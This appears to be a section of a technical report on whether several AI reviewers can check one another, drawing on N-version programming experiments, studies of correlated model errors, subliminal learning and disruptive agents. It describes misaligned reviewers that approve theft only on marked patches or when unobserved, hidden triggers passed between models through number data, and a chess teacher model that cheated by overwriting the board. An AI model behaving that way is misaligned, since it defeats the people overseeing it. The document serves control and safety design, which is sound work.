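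N-variant systems, which Cox and colleagues introduced in 2006, rule out coincident failures for certain kinds of attack. The system sends the same input to two variants of one program. One variant uses only addresses in the lower half of memory, and the other uses only the upper half. Many attacks work by making a program jump to a particular address. Any given address is valid in at most one variant, so the other variant crashes, and a monitor detects the crash and stops the system. This works even if the attacker knows the whole arrangement. It also doesn't require the variants to fail independently, because the design makes it impossible for one such attack to succeed against both.

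The guarantee covers only attacks that need a fixed address. If the program's own logic sends leftover cents to the wrong account, both variants will do so and the monitor will detect no difference.

An equivalent for language models would need two versions of a task that honest instances handle identically, with no single attack able to subvert both. Something close to this may be possible for attacks that depend on exact text. The company could give the payment tool a different random name in each of two instances and have ordinary software translate the names back. A planted instruction that called the tool by one name would then fail in the other instance, and the two sets of actions would differ. But the attacker could write "use the payment tool", and both instances could follow the instruction. Language models can follow an instruction in many wordings, so it is hard to build a variant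 in which a planted instruction has no effect.

A related but weaker method gives identical copies slightly different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues cite records of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronized copies of the same software. The copies were seldom in the same state, and the system survived 82 percent of the failures caused by software. They also cite an experiment that slightly changed inputs that had caused failures and ran them again. The retries failed between 0 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the fault.

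For code review, the company could show one instance the patch as written and another the same patch with the comments removed and the variables renamed. This would probably catch an instruction hidden in a comment and some accidental misreadings. It would do little against misaligned weights, because an instance that understands the renamed code can recognise the same opportunity in it. Asking one instance whether the patch is safe and another whether it is harmful exposes a model that tends to answer "yes" to everything, but a model whose goal is to get the patch deployed will answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

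### Components that choose when to fail

In the probability models in this section, a program fails when it receives an input that it handles incorrectly. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random and independently, from a distribution that doesn't change. A version's failure rate is then the share of these inputs that it gets wrong. Littlewood and colleagues stress that this rate depends on both the program and its environment, and that nobody can predict a program's reliability in one environment by testing it in another.

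An attacker who chooses the inputs changes the environment without changing the program or the value of θ for any input. In the first example, a version failed on 1 percent of inputs because only 2 percent were hard. If the attacker can find the hard inputs and sends only those, the same version fails half the time, and so does a majority vote of three versions.

A misaligned model's behaviour may depend on anything it can notice. It might approve a harmful patch only when a large sum of money is at stake, or only when it doesn't appear to be in a test. For an ordinary program, about 4,600 tests in a row without a failure give 99 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, provided that the tests resemble real use. A model that misbehaves only on patches to the refund code will pass all 4,600 tests if none of them includes such a patch, or if it can tell the tests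 from real work.

Correlations measured in such tests are no more reliable. Two reviewers might make their ordinary mistakes on different patches, so that φ is close to zero, and still both approve any theft whose code carries a certain mark. They could do this without communicating, because training may have given both the same rule. For this kind of approval, θ is 1 on marked patches and 0 on ordinary ones.

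The failure rate of such a model also changes in response to the company's decisions. If the company checks more patches by hand, the model may behave well for longer. If it trusts the model with larger payments after a year of good behaviour, a single theft becomes more worthwhile. A failure rate measured in the first year applies only to the old checks and payment limits, so it can't serve as a fixed p in the formulas above.

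## Experiments on independently written programs

Researchers test whether programs fail independently by having many people write the same program, running every version on the same inputs, and counting how often two or more fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known test in the 1980s, using student programmers. Their result started a long dispute. In 2026, another team repeated the experiment with AI coding agents.

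### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Nine of the programmers were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. Each program receives up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and combines the answers into a decision.

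All the students worked in Pascal from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set of 200, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

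Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each case produced 241 yes-or-no results, including intermediate ones, and a program failed a case if any of them was wrong. They estimated that a million cases correspond to about twenty years of real use.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and the worst failed on 9,656. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that compares the old and new experiments. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

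About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by calculating the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 180 degrees when that point is in the middle and 0 degrees when it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

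But programs that share a mistake don't always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more fail together on only eight cases. Faults that look unrelated can also cause joint failures if they affect the same difficult inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults in more detail.

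The students' shared background doesn't seem to explain the result. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities.

### The dispute over method

Algirdas Avižienis, who proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen in the 1970s, rejected the experiment as a test of his method, and so did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

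The main objection was that the students had worked too casually. Avižienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment. He cited a study by his own group in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, and that they found no evidence that the flight-control study had tested independence. They add that the study's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, so the teams had little room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also found that failures were not independent. It used a process close to the one Avižienis recommended, and one of his former students took part.

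Avižienis was probably right that a better process reduces shared faults. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes a later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell that refined Avižienis's method and tested the programs much more thoroughly. Eleven of the twelve programs had no known faults at the end. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the remaining faults in such programs cause independent failures.

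Bishop also gives a reason why the launch problem may exaggerate joint failures. Many of its conditions hold if any group of radar points meets them, so a program that misjudges one group still gives the right answer if another group meets the condition. The mistake shows only on inputs where no other group does, and those inputs are the same for every program. By Bishop's analysis, this masking alone could make joint failures ten or even a hundred times as common as independence predicts. The NASA problem had little masking, but shared faults still limited the benefit of voting there.

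Similarly, a code reviewer that overlooks one flaw in a patch will still reject the patch if it notices another. Its blind spots therefore matter mainly on patches with a single subtle flaw, which are likely to be hard for the other reviewers too.

Mark Joseph, a former student of Avižienis, also objected that joint failures do harm only if the programs give the same wrong answer, since otherwise no wrong answer gets a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. Joseph has a point about safety, as Knight and Leveson do about liveness. But when reviewers can only accept or reject a patch, any two that are wrong about it have given the same wrong answer, so Joseph's objection doesn't apply.

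Programs written independently from the same specification can share its faults. Bishop reports that specifications caused most of the shared faults in the early experiments, though Knight and Leveson didn't think theirs was to blame. In one experiment, on software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. If the payment company has one agent write a specification and three others implement it, a compromised specification can make all three versions wrong in the same way.

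### One good version or three ordinary ones

In 1997 Les Hatton argued that voting can be worth the money even if failures are not independent. A company that can afford three versions of a program could instead spend the whole budget on one, so the useful comparison is between three ordinary versions with a vote and one excellent version. Hatton thought the three would usually be better.

*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) checks this argument against data from two experiments. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average on 698 cases in a million, while a majority vote among three programs failed on 37, making failures 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one case in a million, so correlated failures removed most of the theoretical benefit. Even so, spending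 three times as much on one program may well not make it 19 times as reliable.

Part of this benefit came from outvoting one bad program. Without the version that failed 9,656 times, a single program failed on 354 cases and a majority of three on 32, an elevenfold improvement.

Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. In Knight and Leveson's data, the improvement from voting first fell to a factor of 7, then rose to a factor of 59 with ten programs removed.

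The NASA data showed roughly the opposite. The researchers ran their programs under six conditions with different simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 64 in a condition where single programs failed on 6 inputs in a thousand, but only by a factor of 2 where they failed on 4 in a hundred thousand. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that a developer can't assume diversity will be worthwhile and has to measure how much the programs' failures depend on each other, which nobody knew how to do well.

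Coding agents have since made it cheap to write extra versions, which removes the cost that worried Hatton's opponents. But they have also made it cheap to test and improve a single version, so Hatton's comparison is still relevant.

### The experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The tools ran 23 models in total, and each model was asked for one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, 69 in all. Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case entry test. Of the other 21, most were missing or crashed immediately, and only four gave wrong answers.

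On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of those 115 come from the worst program, which failed so often that it would overlap with others by chance. This makes the excess look milder than the tenfold excess of 1986. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with about 3 expected under independence.

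One geometric mistake accounts for nearly all the joint failures. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.

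Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity does explain a smaller group of failures, because the specification didn't define how to compare two nearly equal angles. But the circle error looks more like a misunderstanding of geometry, like those the students made in 1986.

Changing the tool or the language helped little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool. The exception was Codex, whose 11 admitted programs never failed.

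Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages don't show which failures voting removed and which remained. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs share an error that makes them fail on the same 419 inputs. A majority vote among three programs fails on all 419 whenever at least two of the three come from those 18. This is true of 5,406 groups, all but 46 of the groups that ever failed.

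| Source of failures | Average for one program | Average for a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| The shared error | 157 | 131 |
| All other errors | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed almost all the failures outside the shared error, but only a sixth of the failures within it. About 209 of the 230 other failures came from the worst program. Without that program, the average number of failures falls from 173 for a single program to about 123 for a majority of three, a much smaller gain than the students' programs achieved without their worst one.

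The company could also have caught the worst program without voting. It failed on about 1 percent of cases, so another thousand tests would almost certainly have exposed it. The shared error is harder to find, because a program that fails on 419 cases in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing a 200-case entry test.

Using larger groups would help only slowly, since programs with the shared error would form a majority in 27 percent of groups of five, compared with 31 percent of groups of three. Stopping whenever the programs disagree would help much more. Only 816 groups of three, or 5 percent, consist entirely of programs with the shared error. In the other 95 percent, at least one program would give the right answer on those inputs, and the disagreement would reveal the problem. Like the reviewers' veto, stopping on disagreement improves safety but reduces liveness.

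These results all come from one small program, written only once with each combination of tool, model and language. The specification has been public for decades, so the models' training data may have included it and other people's solutions.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more problems. It used 224 programming-contest tasks, excluding those that nearly all or almost none of the programs in an existing collection could solve. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust). The prompts asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach, and each model answered five times for every combination of language and prompt.

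Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. They then simulated majority votes and asked how much of the possible benefit these achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of the members).

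An effectiveness of 1 means voting helped as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 means it didn't help. Voting among three programs raised reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90, with an effectiveness of 0.43. Voting among five raised it to 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44.

| Programs in the group share | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
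|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| The same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The same prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The choice of model mattered most, and asking for an unconventional solution had very little effect. All twelve models did better when grouped with other models than with copies of themselves. The choice of partner also made a large difference. Together, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five, while for one pair of weak models, voting with five programs did worse than using a single program.

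But the most diverse group isn't necessarily the most reliable. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had 0.97. One good model beat every combination in this experiment, contrary to what Hatton would have expected. A company should test its best model alone before it pays to have several models vote, and check that the other models are good enough to improve on it.

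Programs were more likely to fail together on edge cases than on ordinary inputs, and copies of the same model were especially alike on edge cases. The payment company's rounding code is most likely to go wrong on unusual amounts, so a second program is less likely to catch errors on the inputs where the company most needs a check.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. Programs with the same flaw can therefore produce different test results, and a different set of inputs might make them fail together.

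The study left out the largest models available at the time. Stronger models tended to have more distinctive failures, so the failures of newer models may overlap less. But contest problems have exact specifications and one correct behaviour, and Nogueira and colleagues expect failures to be less independent in ordinary software.

### Accidental and deliberate faults

In all these experiments, researchers had a reference program or a set of checked outputs, so they could count every failure that their inputs triggered, including cases where most of the programs agreed on a wrong answer. A company that uses voting in production usually has no such reference, so it can detect when programs disagree but not when they all make the same mistake.

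Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish independence for very rare failures, even with a reference. Knight and Leveson note that American aviation rules allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours. Showing with 99 percent confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 4.6 billion hours of operation without a failure.

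The experiments also measured only accidental faults, but a saboteur can choose a trigger that random tests will almost never hit. Suppose an agent writes refund code that misbehaves for one account number in a billion. A million random tests would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting that number, so the program would probably pass them all, just like the 27 that never failed.

Voting could still stop such a fault. If one of three programs contains it and the other two handle that account correctly, they will outvote the faulty one when the request arrives, even if nobody has found the sabotage in the code. This may be the best reason to have several agents write the same critical function, but voting works only if at most one of the three programs contains the fault.

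The company can't use the measured correlations to check whether that condition holds, since models that seldom make the same mistakes may still have learned the same trigger. An effectiveness of 0.44 is therefore not even a rough estimate of how well a vote would resist planted faults.

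## Measurements of language models making the same mistakes

The payment company's reviewers judge code that other models wrote, so the company needs to know how often models misjudge the same code. Most of the evidence comes from exams, because an exam has an answer key and researchers can give every model the same questions. Models from different developers err on the same questions far more often than they would if their errors were independent. It is less clear how much this weakens a vote, partly because the studies measure different things.

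### How often models share wrong answers

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It measures how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On one benchmark, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 percent. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match 33 percent of the time. On another benchmark, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent by chance.

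Random choice is a low baseline, though, because many exam questions have one tempting wrong option. If that option attracts three quarters of all wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally, two models that both answer wrongly will pick the same option 59 percent of the time, even if they have nothing else in common.

Pairs from the same developer matched more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first benchmark and 7 on the second. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different developers. This may be partly because the few questions a strong model misses are likely to include some with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Other strong models will tend to give the same "wrong" answer to those questions.

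Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

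similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance alone. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not only its first choice.) Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

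Similarity also biases models that grade other models. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the resulting mistake as correct, so the company should expect a reviewer that resembles the coding agent to approve too many of the agent's patches.

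### Why the measures can disagree

Suppose two pairs of models each answer 1,000 questions with four options. The figures are invented.

| | Accurate pair | Weaker pair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets wrong | 100 | 400 |
| Questions both get wrong | 50 | 200 |
| Questions on which both give the same wrong answer | 25 | 100 |
| Matching answers when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 50% | 50% |
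| Similarity corrected for chance (Goel and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of errors (used for effective votes) | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Kim and colleagues' measure gives both pairs the same score. The other two measures score the accurate pair as much more alike, even though it is wrong together only a quarter as often as the other pair. Rising similarity among capable models therefore means that joint failures are falling more slowly than we would expect from accuracy alone, not that these models fail together more often than older ones did.

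The 60 percent figure has no counterpart for reviewers that answer only "accept" or "reject", whose wrong answers always match. The company needs to know how often two reviewers are both wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split that rate into two parts. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

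P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

In the table, correlation adds 4 percentage points to each pair's joint error rate. If the models erred independently, that rate would be 1 percent for the accurate pair and 16 percent for the weaker one.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the common advice to pair models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. They had 15 openly published models judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. They used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Joint acceptance varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the company has to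 measure the pair it intends to use, as with independently written programs.

### Votes among many models

Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority label counted as correct. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

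Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94 percent. Kohli tried to recover the shortfall by combining the votes differently, such as by giving accurate judges more weight or estimating each judge's habitual errors. The consistently effective methods recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall on any dataset. Keeping only the best judge from each family left 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges made mistakes on the same items. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers.

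All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of these, or 9.1 percent. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02 percent. A check that requires unanimous approval is therefore much weaker than it looks, although it still does better than one that requires a majority. Some of these errors are debatable, since people disagreed about many of the items. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people gave the same label, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

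A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses language models to check product labels for online shops. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

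*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from testing 15 models on 305 four-option exam questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The models' answers grouped more by ability than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

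Whether voting helps depends on the alternative, though Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. The 15 models averaged 0.746, so the vote did far better than a model picked at random. It did worse than the best model, partly because the weakest model scored 0.577 and its vote counted as much as any other. A company that can test its reviewers on realistic patches should compare the vote with its best reviewer. Voting may still help a company that can't tell which reviewer is best.

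They also report that on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, and take this to mean that the group knows the answers. This is weak evidence, because if fifteen models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time. Letting each of many unreliable reviewers veto a patch has the same weakness, because at least one will object to almost any patch, whether it is harmful or sound.

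*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that the answer format affects how often every model gets a question wrong. When that happens, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. On a set of hard science questions, it almost never happened when the models chose from a list, but it did happen when they had to write their own answers to the same questions. On open-ended questions, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models implied. A company that measures only the correlations between pairs of its reviewers may therefore underestimate how often a harmful patch gets past all of them.

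### Choosing models that write differently

Since the developer's name is a weak guide, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one in how models compose text. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor, which shrinks text by exploiting repeated patterns. Two answers with common patterns compress better together than apart. If C is the compressed size, the distance between answers x and y is

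(C(both together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

For example, suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 900 bytes together, they have no shared patterns that the compressor can use, and the distance is 1. If they compress to 700, the distance is 0.6. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters in every answer and repeated the measurement, which showed how much of the distance came only from length and character frequency. They removed that part and kept the part that depended on the order of the characters.

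Pairs of models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated exams. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted shared wrong answers less well.

Next they formed every possible group of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 given by other groups of equally capable models. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 per 100 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions, and gave no fewer wrong answers than other groups that answered the same number.

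The company can apply the method easily because it needs no answer key and no access to the models' internals. However, Tieman and Markou tested it only on exam questions with fixed answers, not on code review or on agents that use tools. Some of the benefit also comes from models spreading their errors over different wrong answers, which can't happen when the only choices are "accept" and "reject". The diverse models were also somewhat less likely to get the same question wrong, and that part of the benefit could carry over to the release gate.

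### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Once the reviewers are at work, the company has no list of the patches they misjudged. Gorbett and colleagues show that some shared errors can still be proven. They give each model two claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, so we can identify a shared error without knowing which claim is false.

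Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, which proves a joint error rate of at least 6 percent without an answer key. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and don't reveal the mistake.

On three of the datasets, typically 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. The contradictions alone could prove 2 to 11 percent of the claims false. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to find shared errors among the accepted claims. Given one shared error and one correct acceptance, it rated the error more suspicious 82 percent of the time on familiar material, but only about 65 percent of the time on new datasets. Guessing would be right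 50 percent of the time.

The payment company could ask its reviewers whether a patch sends every cent to the right account, and also whether it sends any cent to a wrong one. This would catch careless reviewers that say "yes" to everything, but not a misaligned reviewer that lies consistently.

### From shared mistakes to shared aims

Correlated exam errors are only indirect evidence about correlated misalignment. They may overstate the danger, because models can choose the same wrong answer to a confusing question without sharing an aim. They may also understate it, because models that get different questions wrong can still share an unwanted aim. None of these studies measured how often models from different developers pursue the same harmful aim.

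The company can instead ask how several models could acquire such an aim from a common source, such as training data. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with overlapping training data acquire common biases, and concludes that full independence is unattainable. One poisoned source, such as a widely copied code repository, could enter several developers' training data.

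Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. They can filter out anything visibly harmful, but experiments on "subliminal learning" show that filtering may not be enough.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. In their basic experiment, they instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the filter removed 23 to 38 percent of replies. The researchers then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. After this training, the student tends to name the owl as its favourite animal.

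A control student is trained in the same way on numbers from a teacher without that instruction, so the preference must come from the numbers. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour, and used computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggested that teacher and student must start their later training from the same base model.

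van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and confirmed the effect, but found it uneven. A Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 78 percent of the time after training on numbers from a teacher that liked him, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Yet some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and a model from the French developer Mistral showed almost no effect.

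Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a training method that takes less computation because it adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

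*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the amount of data explains much of the difference between training methods in how often a student model picks up its teacher's preference. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student named cats 3 percent of the time if all its weights were trained, and 87 percent of the time if it was trained with the smallest LoRA add-on. Training all the weights can also pass on the preference, but it takes far more data. A developer that trains on large amounts of another model's output therefore can't rely on the training method to keep such preferences out.

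In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden trigger from one model to another, which is much closer to what worries the payment company than a harmless preference for animals. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. The student's training data contained no names or French, only number lists and the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next words. The student then answered in French on 23.5 percent of requests with a woman's name and never on requests with a man's name.

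In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model and at most 7 percent for students of honest teachers.

The evidence on transfer between different base models is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some in small models, but it was usually far weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. With the same model, the student's preference rose above that of every control student in 97 percent of runs, by a median of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two had started from different random weights and read their training data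 in a different order, this happened in 19 percent of runs and the median rise was 0.8 points.

Having a different base model from the teacher protected the student less when it learned directly from the teacher's next-word probabilities while writing its own text. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass a preference for an animal from one model to a different one in 26 of 30 pairs, and the preference did not pass consistently better between models of the same origin. This method is less "subliminal" because the probabilities can include those of the animal's name. Between two models of different sizes, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger once the researchers excluded animal names.

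A model can acquire another model's traits from the scores that model gives, as well as from its text. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model acquired a judge model's preference from nothing but the scores the judge gave its answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student were built on different models.

The company's list of models that may fail together should therefore record each reviewer's base model and which other models produced or graded its training data. Suppose two vendors build reviewers on the same openly published model, and the first vendor's reviewer becomes misaligned during further training. If the second vendor then trains its reviewer on filtered output from the first vendor's, it may acquire the same fault, even if nobody could find anything wrong with the data. The release gate should count the two vendors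 as one.

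## Experiments with deliberately disruptive members in groups of language models

Researchers have tested groups of language models in which some members are told to work against the rest. In most of these tests, the models talk to each other before they decide. The groups do worse than the theorems on voting would suggest, largely because those theorems assume that honest members follow a fixed rule, and language models don't.

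### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of models the simple task of agreeing on a number. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round it proposes a number, sends the others a short justification, reads theirs and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid only if all the honest agents end with the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer any particular number.

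If every agent is honest, a line of code can solve this task by having each agent adopt the lowest starting number. The language models reached valid agreement in only 41.6 percent of 600 games without a disruptor. The games used groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents and two sizes of the Qwen3 model. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 percent of its games and the smaller in 15.8 percent. Success fell from 46.6 percent in groups of 4 to 33.3 percent in groups of 16. The larger model also succeeded less often when its instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present (59.1 percent) than when they didn't (75.4 percent).

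Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four disruptors to eight honest agents running the larger model, and played 25 games per setting. The success rate fell further. Most failed games ran out of time and few ended with a bad result, so the disruptors mainly harmed liveness.

The disruptors couldn't impersonate anyone, block messages or send different messages to different agents, and this last ability is what makes classical agreement protocols need 3f+1 replicas. But the disruptors could vote on when to stop. With four of them among twelve agents, stopping takes eight votes, so if the disruptors vote to continue, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop. Some of the timeouts may therefore come from the stopping rule.

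The small number of bad results is also weak evidence of safety. The disruptors were told to prevent agreement, and a timeout counted as a win for them, so they had no particular number to push for. With only 25 games, the true rate of bad results could be above 10 percent even if no game ended badly.

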